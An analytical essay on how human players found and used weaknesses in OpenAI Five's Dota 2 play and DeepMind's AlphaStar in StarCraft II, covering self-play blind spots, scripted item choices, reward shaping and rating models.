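Player.One's statistics suggest that humans could win a game without winning the fights. It lists the shortest game as 26 minutes and 32 seconds and the longest as an hour and 11 minutes. These figures must cover only the games humans won, because OpenAI Five had beaten OG in under 21 minutes and surely beat some amateurs even faster. The same passage gives 68 as the most kills by OpenAI Five in one game. If that figure also comes from the human wins, one team destroyed the Ancient even though the bots had killed its heroes 68 times. Player.One doesn't name the team.

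### Signs of the weakness before the Arena

People had noticed the problem with invisibility long before. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* describes an August 2018 match in which commentators and former professionals several times used invisibility to escape with little resistance. The bots also placed wards where they were not much use. OpenAI already knew about this weakness and was working on it.

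The weakness was still there eight months later. After OG's defeat, N0tail told an interviewer that the bots had exploitable flaws in how they played around vision, as Irpan reports. In Dota, vision means what a team can see through the fog of war, and managing it includes revealing invisible heroes. During the Arena, Brockman listed invisibility among the many parts of the game that OpenAI Five could still learn, according to ONE Esports.

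Knowing about a weakness was not enough for OG to beat OpenAI Five. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG chose their line-up for the first game to exploit what they saw as its trouble with early ganks and unpredictable play. Topias "Topson" Taavitsainen played Riki, a hero who can turn invisible, in the middle lane, but OG lost. They had never played this version before and had only one more game to adjust, while an Arena team could lose, change its plan and queue again.

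The difference may also lie in how the parts of the ten-win strategy supported one another. Split-pushing threatens buildings, but a lone attacker is likely to die without a reliable way to escape, and invisibility helps with that. Cutting creeps gives both tactics more time to work. No published account separates the contribution of each part, so one of them may have mattered little.

### Did the team exploit OpenAI Five?

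Luck cannot explain ten wins in a row. Even a team with a 24% chance of winning each game would win ten straight about once in 1.6 million attempts. To have a one-in-twenty chance of winning ten games out of ten, a team would need about a 74% chance of winning each one. The reports don't record how often ainodehna's team lost before or after its streak, so this is not an estimate of its overall win rate. But the team was very probably the favourite by the time it had settled on its plan. It also used the same approach consistently, so its wins were repeatable, as the definition of an exploit requires.

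The wins also depended on OpenAI Five's mistakes. It let invisible heroes escape and failed to defend its Ancient in time. The evidence for the first mistake is fairly good, because PC Gamer described it in 2018 and Brockman still acknowledged it during the Arena. The only evidence for the second comes from ONE Esports. OpenAI published no experiment in which it fixed either mistake and then played the same team again.

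It is harder to judge whether the plan would have failed against equally strong humans. People split-push against each other too, and cutting creeps is an ordinary part of the game, so neither is an exploit by itself. But a competent human team would start buying sentry wards after an invisible hero had escaped a few times, and would send someone back to defend when the Ancient came under attack. Human opponents, unlike a frozen program, would also be better prepared each time if a team played the same way ten times in a row.

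A specific flaw in OpenAI Five is a more plausible explanation for the streak than this team being better at Dota. Four professional teams had lost every game they played against the program between October 2018 and April 2019. Even if ainodehna's teammates were professionals playing under unfamiliar names, they would have had to be far better than those teams to win ten in a row by general skill, which is hard to believe. On the available evidence, the streak counts as an exploit.

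It was still demanding, because five people had to coordinate across three lanes, stay alive against very accurate opponents and keep this up until the Ancient fell. This may be why no other team came close to ten wins, even with whole chat servers dedicated to the search. It is also unclear from the reports when during the weekend the streak took place, so other teams may have had little time to copy it.

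### Alpha Red's win

Alpha Red's victory looks very different. The team won after 45 minutes, about the usual length of a Dota game, and led OpenAI Five by 34 kills to 24, so it did not rely on avoiding the program. A kill lead does not decide a game of Dota, but it suggests that Alpha Red did at least as well as OpenAI Five in the fights, where the program was supposed to be strongest.

ONE Esports mentions allegations that the human side cheated, but gives no details and does not say whether anyone confirmed them. If the win was genuine, it does not need a special explanation. Professional teams could have had a modest chance of winning each earlier game and still lost them all, so OpenAI Five's unbroken run against them did not prove that they could not beat it. An occasional loss to a professional team was likely once enough of them tried.

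Nothing in the published account meets the tests for an exploit. ONE Esports reports only one win and doesn't describe any mistake by OpenAI Five that Alpha Red knew how to provoke. Winning more fights also works against humans, so a similar performance could well have beaten another professional team. The more cautious reading is that a strong team played well. Alpha Red may have noticed a weakness during the game and used it, but that is a guess without a replay or an account from the players.

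The remaining 27 winning teams fall somewhere between these two cases. Most of their players were strong enough that a win alone isn't evidence of an exploit, and none of the teams won often enough to rule out luck. Some may have used parts of the same split-pushing plan, since players were sharing ideas all weekend. Others may have outplayed the bots in fights, as Alpha Red apparently did.

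## Why did those strategies work against OpenAI Five?

The strategies most likely worked because OpenAI Five had learned only from games against versions of itself, which did not play the way the ten-win team did. OpenAI's engineers knew about this risk and tried to reduce it by varying the opponents and conditions in training. Other features of the program may have contributed. Scripts bought its items, its inputs had gaps, it placed wards badly, its rewards favoured intermediate goals, and it could plan only a limited time ahead. OpenAI documented these features, but no published experiment shows which of them, if any, caused the losses.

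### Practice against old versions

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against the latest version of itself and 20% against past versions. Berner and colleagues included the past versions to prevent "strategy collapse", the forgetting that can result when self-play cycles through strategies.

Every ten training iterations, a copy of the current network joined the pool of past opponents. Each past version *i* had a quality score, *q*ᵢ, and its chance of selection, *p*ᵢ, was proportional to e raised to that score:

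pᵢ = e^(qᵢ) / (sum of e^(q) over all past versions)

A new arrival started with the highest score in the pool. If a past version beat the current one, its score stayed the same. If it lost, its score fell:

qᵢ ← qᵢ − η / (N pᵢ)

Here N is the number of past versions and η is a constant, which OpenAI set at 0.01. Suppose the pool contains only three versions:

| Past version | Score q | e^q | Chance of selection p | Fall in q after one loss |
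|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | −2 | 0.135 | 9% | 0.037 |
| Middle | −1 | 0.368 | 24% | 0.014 |
| Recent | 0 | 1 | 67% | 0.005 |

The old version's score falls the most after a loss, but it also plays least often, so if all three versions always lose, each score falls by the same average of 0.01/3, or about 0.0033, per game against the pool. The score of a version that still wins half its games falls half as fast. If the old version won half its games while the other two kept losing, its chance of selection would rise from 9% to about 21% after 600 games against the pool. Training would therefore select opponents more often if they could still win.

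Training against a pool of its earlier versions protects a program against forgetting strategies it has already encountered, but it does little to prepare the program for a strategy that none of those versions has played.

### Random changes to the training games

OpenAI also varied the training games, partly to prepare the program for the different ways humans play and partly to stop it from settling into one routine. Each game used random line-ups from the hero pool. Heroes started with random changes to their gold, armour and other attributes, much as in the one-on-one bot's training, and Roshan's health could be anywhere between zero and its full value.

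The items varied too. The scripts normally bought a fixed set for each hero, but in training they randomly dropped some items and added others, in proportion to how often people bought them for that hero. This was the only part of the system that used data from human games. The variation gave the program practice against unusual items, though Berner and colleagues note that a team with randomly chosen items probably plays worse than one with a carefully designed set.

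One of the changes addressed grouping. At one stage of development, the five bots tended to stay together in a single lane and fight whoever came. This brought quick rewards but gave up the gold and experience available in the other lanes. OpenAI began assigning each hero to a random subset of lanes and deducting 0.15 points of reward for every second it spent elsewhere. The penalty for seven seconds in the wrong lane was therefore slightly larger than the one-point penalty for dying. OpenAI says the assignments ended at a random point in each game.

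Berner and colleagues compared training with and without lane assignments and found that the assignments helped little. However, they measured strength against the usual reference programs, so they could have missed an improvement against people who split-push. The assignments were also imperfect training for defending against split-pushing, because they spread the heroes out for part of the game but didn't encourage attackers to leave when defenders arrived and attack somewhere else.

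### Why copies may not play like people

Random changes alter the conditions of a game, but the network still chooses the plan. An opponent in self-play might have an item that makes it invisible, but it would use the item as OpenAI Five does. In the first game against OG, for example, OG picked the invisible hero Riki, whom Berner and colleagues describe as "a character very differently played by humans and by OpenAI Five". With random line-ups from a pool of 17 heroes, Riki would have appeared in about half of the training games or more, so the program had plenty of experience with him, but not with how people play him.

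Split-pushing could disappear from self-play in a similar way. If a copy sends one hero to attack a tower alone, the opposing copies react quickly and coordinate well, so the hero usually dies, and training makes another attempt less likely. The tactic might work if the hero also knew how to escape and its teammates also cut creeps, but the network would gain little reward until it tried all of this together. Once the copies stop split-pushing, they also stop practising how to defend against it.

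Berner and colleagues saw something similar when they gave the program new actions. Sometimes it quickly learned never to use one, so it didn't discover the few situations where the action helped. But they published no figures on how often copies split-pushed in training, so the explanation for the ten-win strategy remains an inference.

The developers' comments support the view that self-play left OpenAI Five unprepared for these strategies. Answering players' questions on Reddit during the Arena weekend, Susan Zhang wrote that OpenAI Five had learned to counter the strategies it developed during its own training. Przemysław "Psyho" Dębiak denied that it could only push with all five heroes. He added that it greatly underestimated how well such a push would work against people because it played only against itself. Its copies were better than people at defending against group attacks. Self-play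 could just as easily make the program underestimate attacks that people carry out better than its copies do.

The restricted hero pool may have made split-pushing even rarer. In a forum thread that gwern started before the Arena, one commenter called split-pushing the typical counter to an early group push and said the pool of 17 left out the heroes best suited to it. If so, the copies of OpenAI Five had less reason to discover the strategy. The ten-win team still split-pushed successfully with the heroes available.

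Lack of time is a poor explanation for OpenAI Five's trouble with invisibility. OpenAI excluded invisibility from its June 2018 matches, but the weakness was already known in August, eight months before the Arena.

More ordinary training on human games would probably not have helped either. David Farhi, another developer, explained in nadipity's thread that human games would "just get drowned out" by millions of games between bots. All the Arena games played by then amounted to less data than one training iteration, which took about a minute. To learn from its losses, the program would have needed many games that recreated the same situations. One player suggested special scenarios to teach it about wards and invisibility, and Zhang replied that the team had tried several ways of randomising games for this, including the changes to Roshan's health. Another approach is to train opponents to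 find weaknesses, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar's exploiter agents.

### Scripted decisions

More training could not directly improve the decisions that OpenAI had scripted. In a post quoted by ONE Esports, Brockman called these scripted parts "a clear weakness that won't change with training", but also described them as just a handicap. He thought OpenAI Five could learn to handle invisibility, however.

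The scripts controlled the courier, chose items and abilities in a mostly fixed order, and decided which items a hero kept ready for use and which went into its backpack, where items are inactive. They also kept each hero supplied with a set of consumables, such as healing items, until a certain point in the game. The scripts could not adjust much to the opponent. If a human team bought items to destroy buildings quickly, the network could change how its heroes moved and fought, but it could not buy different items in response.

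This makes Brockman's distinction less clear. A human team can respond to invisible heroes by buying more sentry wards, but nadipity confirmed that scripts decided when OpenAI Five bought wards. The network could learn to use the items it received, but it could not buy more if the scripts bought too few. Scripts may have contributed to the trouble with invisibility, although it is not known whether the bots ran short of items that reveal invisible heroes in the games they lost.

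OpenAI had tried to replace some of the scripts. In one experiment, the network learned to move items between the backpack and the active slots, but did so no better than the script. Training then became unstable in the weeks before the match with OG. The developers suspected that newly added actions were damaging the network, so they went back to an earlier version, which also removed the learned item swapping. According to Dębiak, experiments in which the network learned what to buy were promising, but the team ran out of time. These scripts stayed because of practical problems and the deadline, and the experiments do not show that the network was incapable of learning the decisions.

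OpenAI Five beat OG while using the scripts, so they cannot have been a decisive weakness against every opponent. The scripts would matter most against a plan that required an unusual response, as invisibility combined with split-pushing may have.

### Missing information

Some failures came from gaps in what the network could observe. The hero Sniper has an ability, Shrapnel, that rains projectiles on an area for several seconds. OpenAI explained in June 2018 that until recently the network had received no information about where these areas were. It learned to walk out of them when its health fell, but not to avoid entering them.

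In April 2019, a player in the Reddit thread wrote that the bots still could not see Shrapnel. The player added that they could locate Fissure, a temporary wall of rock created by the hero Earthshaker, only when it unexpectedly changed their path. Zhang answered "+1" and wrote that developers inevitably miss some observations. This reply confirms that the bots lacked some information, but it is less clear that the player was right about Shrapnel. Berner and colleagues list area spells near each hero among the bots' inputs, and OpenAI had improved that information in January 2019, so the bots may have had it by April without using it well.

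The trouble with Fissure is better documented. PC Gamer described a bot in August 2018 that stood still when a Fissure wall blocked its path. Berner and colleagues write that the program had difficulty with the shape of the wall, which made Earthshaker a weaker hero in training games. The program therefore gave him a low value when choosing its team.

However, missing inputs do not readily explain the ten-win strategy. The network's inputs included whether a hero was invisible and the current and recent health of buildings on both sides. For an enemy hero out of sight, they included the last known details and the time since the hero was last seen. If the network failed to defend a building under attack, a lack of information about the attack was probably not the reason.

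A limit on the network's inputs might have helped these strategies work. Jonathan Raiman wrote in the thread that when the map was crowded, the network received detailed information only about the nearest units. The limit was 30 creeps per side, so a wave attacking a distant building could be left out. But the network also received a coarse map with the number of creeps in each of 100 areas, so it would still have had rough information about the wave.

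### Poor warding

Observer wards reveal the area around them, which helps a team notice a lone attacker before they threaten a building. From the start, OpenAI Five had trouble placing wards. In August 2018, OpenAI reported that the bots often dropped them in the direction they were walking. The same part of the network controlled both movement and ward placement, and the developers suspected that it had mostly specialised in movement, so they split it into two copies that could learn separately.

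Players in the Arena still saw the bots put four wards in the same spot. Zhang theorized that the bots were emptying their item slots to make room for something more valuable, and nadipity likewise wrote that they often used up unwanted items immediately, especially when their slots were full. If this is correct, the bad warding came partly from the scripts, which bought the wards and managed the backpack, and partly from the bots' sensible response to having too many items. Dębiak, however, called warding "one of those weird mysteries" and thought it had been much better in August 2018.

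With fewer useful wards, OpenAI Five would have had more trouble tracking human players as they moved between lanes. That would not explain why it was slow to protect its Ancient, because a team can always see its own buildings.

### Rewards and planning

OpenAI Five did not train on wins and losses alone. Victory may come half an hour after an important decision, so OpenAI also rewarded steps that usually help a team win, such as gaining gold and destroying buildings. This is called reward shaping. To stop the large rewards of the late game from dominating training, OpenAI reduced every reward except the one for winning by 40% for each ten minutes of play:

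| Event | Base reward | After 10 minutes | After 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Destroying barracks | 6 | 3.6 | 0.78 |
| Destroying a tower at the edge of the base | 4.5 | 2.7 | 0.58 |
| Losing a hero | −1 | −0.6 | −0.13 |

Barracks are buildings inside the base, and destroying them makes the attacker's creeps stronger. Each team also lost whatever reward the other gained, so failing to defend a building reduced a team's own reward.

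Berner and colleagues thought the shaped reward had probably influenced the program's style. A possible example comes from the first game against OG, when all five bots were attacking a tower and a few human heroes came to defend it. Just before the tower fell, most of the bots left to chase the defenders a fair distance away. Kills bring immediate gold and experience, so this behaviour fits a program that learned to value quick gains, although chasing defenders can also be good play.

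The shaped reward did not always match the chance of winning. While investigating a technical fault, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero let it win about 55% of its games against the unchanged version. Training had missed this improvement, and the researchers believed this was because the change left the shaped reward about the same. But this was a general weakness, with no obvious connection to invisibility or split-pushing.

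The rewards are an even weaker explanation for OpenAI Five's failure to defend the Ancient. Late in the game, winning was worth much more than any other single event in the table, and damage to the Ancient carried its own reward. By the end of training, the five heroes shared all rewards equally, so no hero could gain at its teammates' expense by joining a fight instead of defending.

Berner and colleagues also trained a small-scale agent on wins and losses alone. It learned far more slowly but consistently beat a hand-written bot. It seemed weaker early in the game and better at coordinating fights later. No one tested whether training this way made an agent harder for people to exploit.

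How far ahead the program could plan is another possible limit. At each step into the future, training multiplied a reward by a discount factor, γ, slightly below 1. Berner and colleagues define the planning horizon H as

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the game time per step, 0.133 seconds. A reward one horizon away counts for about 37% of its full value. OpenAI lengthened the horizon from 60 seconds to 840 during training. At the longest setting, a reward 14 minutes away still counted for 37%, and one five minutes away for about 70%. In separate experiments, agents won more games after training with longer horizons, up to 6–12 minutes, though each increase helped less than the last. Short horizons did hold the program back, but the final setting was long enough to cover an attack on several buildings.

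Training with a long horizon does not guarantee that a program will plan far ahead when it plays. Raiman told players that OpenAI Five committed to specific towers and other objectives 60 to 90 seconds ahead. His estimate came from extra outputs that predicted which buildings each hero would help destroy. Those outputs gave less weight to distant events, with a horizon of only two minutes, so they were poorly suited to revealing longer plans. Dębiak was surprised by how well OpenAI Five learned to move heroes between lanes early in the game despite the immediate loss of reward, which is evidence that it could learn to give up something now for a later benefit.

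The way the network learned to use its memory may have been a tighter limit. Training adjusted the network on stretches of 16 steps, or about two seconds. Its memory could last longer, but training could not directly trace a success back to something the network had stored minutes earlier. This might have made it harder for the network to learn, for example, that one opponent kept returning to the same lane. No experiment tested whether this affected the Arena losses.

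### A bug or a limit of learning?

The developers often did not know why the program failed at something. When a player asked what had been unexpectedly hard for it to learn, Dębiak listed warding, item swapping, switching the settings of an item called Power Treads, and choosing which barracks to destroy first. He warned that some of these failures probably came from bugs or mistakes by the team. He wrote in nadipity's thread that in such a complex project it was very hard to tell whether a task was difficult for AI or "humans did something wrong".

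A weakness in the Arena could have come from a faulty reward or a missing input, even if the same learning method could have handled the situation without the error. Such errors can be hard to notice because a strong program can win despite them. In June 2018, OpenAI found a bug that heavily penalised heroes for reaching level 25 in the code behind a version that beat amateur teams.

After the Arena, OpenAI planned to study how much OpenAI Five relied on large-scale decisions and how much on snap judgments, according to GamesBeat. Zhang also told players that the team would watch the games OpenAI Five lost. But the paper by Berner and colleagues reports only the Arena's overall results and does not analyse those games.

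To separate the causes, OpenAI would have had to change one part of the program at a time and have the same team play the same strategy against each version. For example, one version could have let the network buy its own wards, and another could have added split-pushing opponents to training. If the strategy stopped working against only one version, that would be good evidence that the part changed in that version was the cause.

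## How did MaNa beat AlphaStar in January 2019?

MaNa beat AlphaStar by repeatedly flying a few units into its base. AlphaStar brought its whole army home each time, and MaNa used the delay to build a stronger army. AlphaStar had won all ten of its earlier games against professionals, but the players had little chance to exploit a weakness because DeepMind used a different agent, a separately trained version of the program, for every game.

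### The matches

DeepMind played the ten games in December 2018 and kept the results secret until a live broadcast on 24 January 2019 (dates from Korzekwa, 2019, *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*). The broadcast showed some of the recorded games, and then MaNa played one live game against a new agent.

| Date | Opponent | Agents | View of the map | Training time | AlphaStar's result |
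|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2018 | TLO | 5 | Zoomed out | About 7 days | 5–0 |
| 19 December 2018 | MaNa | 5 | Zoomed out | Up to 14 days | 5–0 |
| 24 January 2019 | MaNa | 1 | Movable camera | 7 days | 0–1 |

All the games were Protoss against Protoss on the map Catalyst. TLO normally plays Zerg, so he was at a disadvantage. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, estimated that MaNa was about 1,000 MMR points stronger than TLO at Protoss, enough to beat him 99% of the time. DeepMind ranked MaNa among the ten best Protoss players in the world. AlphaStar's five wins against MaNa are therefore much better evidence of its strength than its five wins against TLO.

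### A new agent for each game

By December, DeepMind's league contained hundreds of agents. DeepMind chose the professionals' opponents by drawing at random from a Nash distribution. This is a set of agents, each with its own probability of selection, that no single agent in the league can beat on average. DeepMind drew "without replacement", so no agent could play twice.

The agents differed partly because DeepMind gave them different goals. Most were rewarded only for winning. Vinyals described one that received 1 point for a win, or 2 if it had also built at least one disruptor, a unit that fires a slow explosive ball. This was presumably the agent that beat TLO with a force that gwern, in notes made during the broadcast, called very heavy on disruptors. Another beat him with carriers, large ships that launch small fighters, and a good answer to disruptors would not have helped him much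 in that game.

Random selection can protect agents that are individually easy to exploit. Suppose one program always plays rock, another always paper and a third always scissors. Each has the maximum exploitability of 0.5, because an opponent who knows which program is playing can win every time. But if one of the three is picked at random with equal probability and the opponent doesn't know which, every move scores 0.5 on average, so the group's exploitability is 0.

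StarCraft players have an advantage over this opponent because they can scout and change their plans during a game. But they still have to find the weakness and use it before the game ends. Shamus Young wrote in The Escapist's *AI Hasn’t Really Mastered StarCraft II* that the professionals often spotted a weakness and felt they could have won a second game against the same agent. Matches between humans usually have several games, so each player has time to learn the other's habits.

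Switching between agents does not help against a weakness they all share. MaNa thought AlphaStar's general approach was fairly similar in all his games, even though he faced different agents. In particular, he noticed that it hardly ever moved on from basic units to more advanced ones.

### Did speed hide bad strategy?

AlphaStar often built large numbers of stalkers, which are basic, mobile soldiers that can shoot at both ground and air units from long range. Relying on them should have been a serious handicap against a professional, who could counter them with immortals, slow walking tanks that do heavy damage to stalkers. In the fourth game, MaNa had a strong force of immortals, but AlphaStar attacked it with stalkers from three sides, controlled all three groups precisely, and won a battle it would normally have lost.

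Many viewers argued that no human could have done this, and that AlphaStar had won through speed. DeepMind replied that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either professional. But the averages are misleading, because professionals make many unnecessary clicks and AlphaStar could save its actions for battles. Vinyals said DeepMind had capped AlphaStar at 50 actions in any five seconds, a rate of 600 per minute. The version that later played on the ladder could take fewer than half as many.

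Korzekwa examined recordings of MaNa's December games and 15 games between human professionals. In MaNa's second game, he peaked at 615 actions per minute over five seconds, and AlphaStar peaked at 495. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building, which made little difference to the game. AlphaStar reached its peak during the battle that probably decided it.

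In the human games, players usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute during combat, and Korzekwa could not find a clear case above 450. In its games against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged more than 500 for at least five seconds on six occasions, without any misplaced clicks. Korzekwa had to judge by eye which actions belonged to combat, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large. MaNa also thought unit control was the main reason he lost. He said AlphaStar had won whenever their armies were about the same size.

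DeepMind disagreed and attributed the wins to better decisions. It pointed out that the new agent with a camera had almost the same rating as one with the zoomed-out view. But those ratings came from games against other agents, which were just as fast and precise, so they cannot show how AlphaStar would have done against humans without its speed advantage.

The December wins probably hid strategic weaknesses. If an agent can win with stalkers even when the opponent has the right answer to them, training does little to teach it when to build something else. Someone who had watched AlphaStar before and after DeepMind tightened its limits told Rock Paper Shotgun that the agent had often favoured a single unit and won with one perfect attack, but began to play more varied strategies soon after the change.

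### The live game

AlphaStar started the live game well. It raided MaNa's workers with oracles, flying units that kill workers quickly, and fought off a small counter-raid. Viewers who discussed the game afterwards thought it was clearly ahead at this stage, with a higher income and three bases to MaNa's two. The fullest published account is The Escapist's *Human Ingenuity Beats AI’s Machine Precision*, also by Young. It describes AlphaStar gathering a massive army and setting off to attack MaNa's base.

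MaNa then sent a couple of units into AlphaStar's base in a warp prism, a flying Protoss transport. Viewers identified the units as immortals. They could do some damage, but not enough to threaten AlphaStar with defeat. StarCraft players call this tactic harassment, and it is meant to distract the opponent and make them spend time and resources on defence.

AlphaStar turned its entire army around and marched it home. When the army arrived, MaNa picked up his units and flew away. The army set off across the map again, MaNa came back, and AlphaStar turned around as before. According to Young, this continued until MaNa had an army large enough to win.

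AlphaStar had several better options. It could have ignored the raid and attacked MaNa's base, where its much larger army would probably have done more damage. It could also have left a few stalkers at home, built defensive structures, or built one or two phoenixes, fast fighters that attack aircraft. Instead it kept building oracles, which cannot shoot at flying units. One of the December agents had done better in MaNa's fifth game, where, according to one viewer's detailed account, a phoenix stopped him from using a warp prism effectively.

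MaNa used the time to build a force of immortals and research upgrades for it. Viewers disagreed about which upgrades he had, but agreed that AlphaStar had none. Its army was still mainly stalkers, and one viewer noticed that they also lacked blink, a short-range teleport that had helped stalkers escape in the December games.

MaNa finally attacked with everything he had. A viewer in gwern's discussion thread recalled the commentators asking where AlphaStar's units were, and gwern thought MaNa had seen a group of them go past without doing anything. In the battle that followed, AlphaStar's precise control could not save its stalkers from MaNa's immortals, and it lost.

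### Camera, training or blind spot?

Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* stressed that AlphaStar lost as soon as DeepMind took away its zoomed-out view. Korzekwa also suspected that the camera change was one of the main causes of the loss. The new agent had to remember what was happening off-screen, and it seemed less willing than the December agents to split its army or deal with events on opposite sides of the map.

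But the agent clearly detected the raids, because its army turned back whenever the warp prism appeared. A viewer made this point to DeepMind's researchers the day after the broadcast, arguing that AlphaStar had misjudged the situation. The camera may have made it harder to leave some units at home while the rest attacked, but it does not explain why the whole army returned. DeepMind had also trained an agent with the zoomed-out view for the same seven days. A game in which MaNa tried his raids against that agent would have shown how much the camera mattered, but DeepMind reported none.

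Korzekwa's other main hypothesis was that the camera agent lost because it had trained for too short a time. The agents that played TLO had trained for about as long, and they lost 94% of their league games against the agents that beat MaNa. If that comparison holds, MaNa faced a weaker opponent in January than the agents that had beaten him.

But the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The league was new when TLO's opponents trained in it, whereas the camera agent spent its seven days playing against a league that was already strong. DeepMind estimated the camera agent's rating at more than 7,000 MMR, about the level of the best humans, so general weakness is a poor explanation for the loss. As with OpenAI Five's ratings, a high number doesn't rule out a blind spot that none of the other agents exploited.

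TLO's comments are the best evidence that AlphaStar already had this blind spot in December. After seeing all ten December games, he said that its agents often pulled back a large part of their army to deal with minor harassment, and that they coped worse than he had expected when several things happened at once. He had also seen the live game by then, which may have affected his memory of the others. If he was right, the December agents shared the habit to some degree, but their opponents did not fully exploit it.

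Korzekwa did not dismiss this possibility, but pointed out that nobody outside DeepMind could tell whether any agent in the league had used similar harassment. DeepMind added exploiter agents to the league only later. At the time, David Silver, another of the project's leaders, agreed that MaNa seemed to have exploited a weakness, but could not say whether it came from the camera, the shorter training or the opponents the agent had met.

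### What MaNa had learned

MaNa had five weeks between his defeats and the live game. He could not practise against the new agent, but he knew much more about how AlphaStar played. In a post quoted by Fortune (2019), TLO had defended him against viewers who thought he had played badly in December, stressing how hard it was to face such an unfamiliar opponent.

MaNa recalled that in the December games he often saw AlphaStar building many basic soldiers early on, which usually means an all-out attack when a human does it. He expected to lose within a minute, so he spent too much on defence and neglected his economy. He realised only later that AlphaStar never fully committed to an attack and always kept its economy going.

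MaNa also copied AlphaStar by building more workers than professionals considered efficient. He tried this in a few practice games before doing it in the live game, and he thought it had worked well. The extra workers probably made the early oracle raids less damaging, so he still had a chance of winning when he began his own harassment.

Preparation therefore probably helped MaNa survive the early game, but it is less clear whether he had planned the raids. Warp prism harassment is common between Protoss players, so he may have started it out of habit and continued when he saw how AlphaStar reacted. He had watched all ten December games by the day after the broadcast, but it is not known whether he had seen TLO's before playing.

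### Was it an exploit?

MaNa's one win after five defeats is, by itself, weak evidence that he found an exploit. If he had a 20% chance of winning each game, he would have lost the first five about a third of the time, and he could still have won the sixth without an exploit.

The game itself is much better evidence. The same simple raid worked several times because AlphaStar made the same mistake each time. A human professional might overreact to the first raid, but would soon leave a few units at home. After his December defeats, MaNa said that much of his play relied on "forcing mistakes". Against a human, he would have had to keep finding new ways to force them.

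His win therefore counts as an exploit, though the case is less certain than for the team that beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row. MaNa repeated the trick only within a single game, and he also played that game well in other ways. Even if AlphaStar had handled the raids better, it might still have lost to his immortals, because it had no good plan for a long game. DeepMind never arranged a rematch with the same agent, so we don't know whether he could have won that way again.

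## Were AlphaStar's ladder losses exploits?

A few of AlphaStar's 29 ladder losses look like exploits, but its overall record is close to what a strong human player would have. The best candidates are early attacks from buildings next to its base and two games that resemble MaNa's warp prism raids in January. The ladder test could not show whether these were exploits, because opponents did not know when they were playing AlphaStar and had little opportunity to use a weakness twice.

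### The test on Battle.net

In July 2019, players on the European server received a notice that they could opt in to games against AlphaStar, and most did, according to Vinyals and colleagues. Battle.net's usual matchmaking system chose the opponents. AlphaStar played under anonymous account names, as many people do, and received no information about who its opponent was. Its opponents knew it was on the ladder, but not whether they were facing it in a particular game.

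Blizzard had changed the ladder's maps a few weeks before the test. DeepMind did not retrain AlphaStar, which played only on the four old maps that remained in the new pool of seven. This was within the normal rules, since human players can also exclude up to three maps, but it meant that AlphaStar did not have to play on maps it had not trained on.

AlphaStar acted more slowly than in January and had to move a camera, so it could not see some details of enemy units outside the camera's view. It could still select its own units anywhere on the map without looking at them. Liu (2021), whose critical study *Rethinking of AlphaStar* describes all 90 final games, calls this a "fake camera". By Liu's count, camera movements made up 32% of AlphaStar's actions in its Protoss games and 49% of its opponents', so AlphaStar could spend more of its actions controlling units. Vinyals and colleagues concede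 that people select distant units less flexibly, but write that AlphaStar did not seem to exploit the difference.

DeepMind tested three snapshots of each race's agent:

| Snapshot | Training | Games per race | Place among ranked players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Imitation of human games only | 30 | Top 16% |
| Mid | 27 days of league training | 60 | Top 0.5% |
| Final | 44 days of league training | 30 | Top 0.15% |

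AlphaStar rose from roughly the top 14,000 players on the server to the top 450 in the first 27 days of league training, and to about the top 135 in the remaining 17. Over the whole period, its average rating rose from 3,699 MMR to about 6,050. The improvement in the last 17 days may have been smaller than it looks, because the Mid snapshot, taken at day 27, was still gaining rating when DeepMind stopped testing it.

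DeepMind stopped the ladder test because players had identified the accounts. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, after 50 games some players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. Their replays showed actions that would be very difficult, if not impossible, for a person. For the Final snapshot, DeepMind used more accounts and switched between them regularly.

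This secrecy made the test a better measure of AlphaStar's general strength, since nobody could prepare to play it. Unlike MaNa and the Arena's ten-win team, ladder players also lacked the advantage of knowing their opponent.

### Results and the rating model

The Final snapshots won 61 of their 90 games:

| AlphaStar's race | MMR | All games | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
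| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

One of the Protoss wins came against a player who left after a second. DeepMind calculated the ratings with a formula from Blizzard, which gives a player's chance of beating an opponent as approximately

P(win) = Φ((r − rᵢ) / 568)

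Here r is the player's rating, rᵢ is the opponent's, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the rating gap into a probability. Equally rated players each have a 50% chance of winning, which rises to 64% for a player rated 200 points higher and 76% for one rated 400 points higher. AlphaStar's rating is the value of r that makes its actual results most likely. As a check, DeepMind applied the same method to TLO's 200 most recent matches and got 6,334, compared with the 6,336 that Battle.net reported.

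Vinyals and colleagues also compared AlphaStar's win rates at different rating gaps with the formula's predictions. The two matched closely, as they did for human players rated above 6,000. This is evidence against an easy exploit, because if weaker players could have beaten AlphaStar with a simple trick, it would have lost to them more often than the formula predicts.

Liu does not list the opponents' exact ratings, but does give their leagues. Grandmaster is the highest league, and Master is the one below it:

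| AlphaStar's race | Wins against Grandmasters | Wins against Masters | Wins against unranked players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 11 of 14 | 14 of 15 | 0 of 1 |
| Terran | 5 of 15 | 13 of 14 | 0 of 1 |
| Zerg | 7 of 13 | 11 of 16 | 0 of 1 |
| All | 23 of 42 | 38 of 45 | 0 of 3 |

AlphaStar won 55% of its games against Grandmasters and 84% against Masters, so stronger players beat it more often. Three opponents were unranked, but Liu thought two of them played at Grandmaster level, so they do little to weaken this pattern. The Zerg agent's losses look more like exploits, because it lost five of its 16 games against Masters, while the Protoss and Terran agents together lost two of 29.

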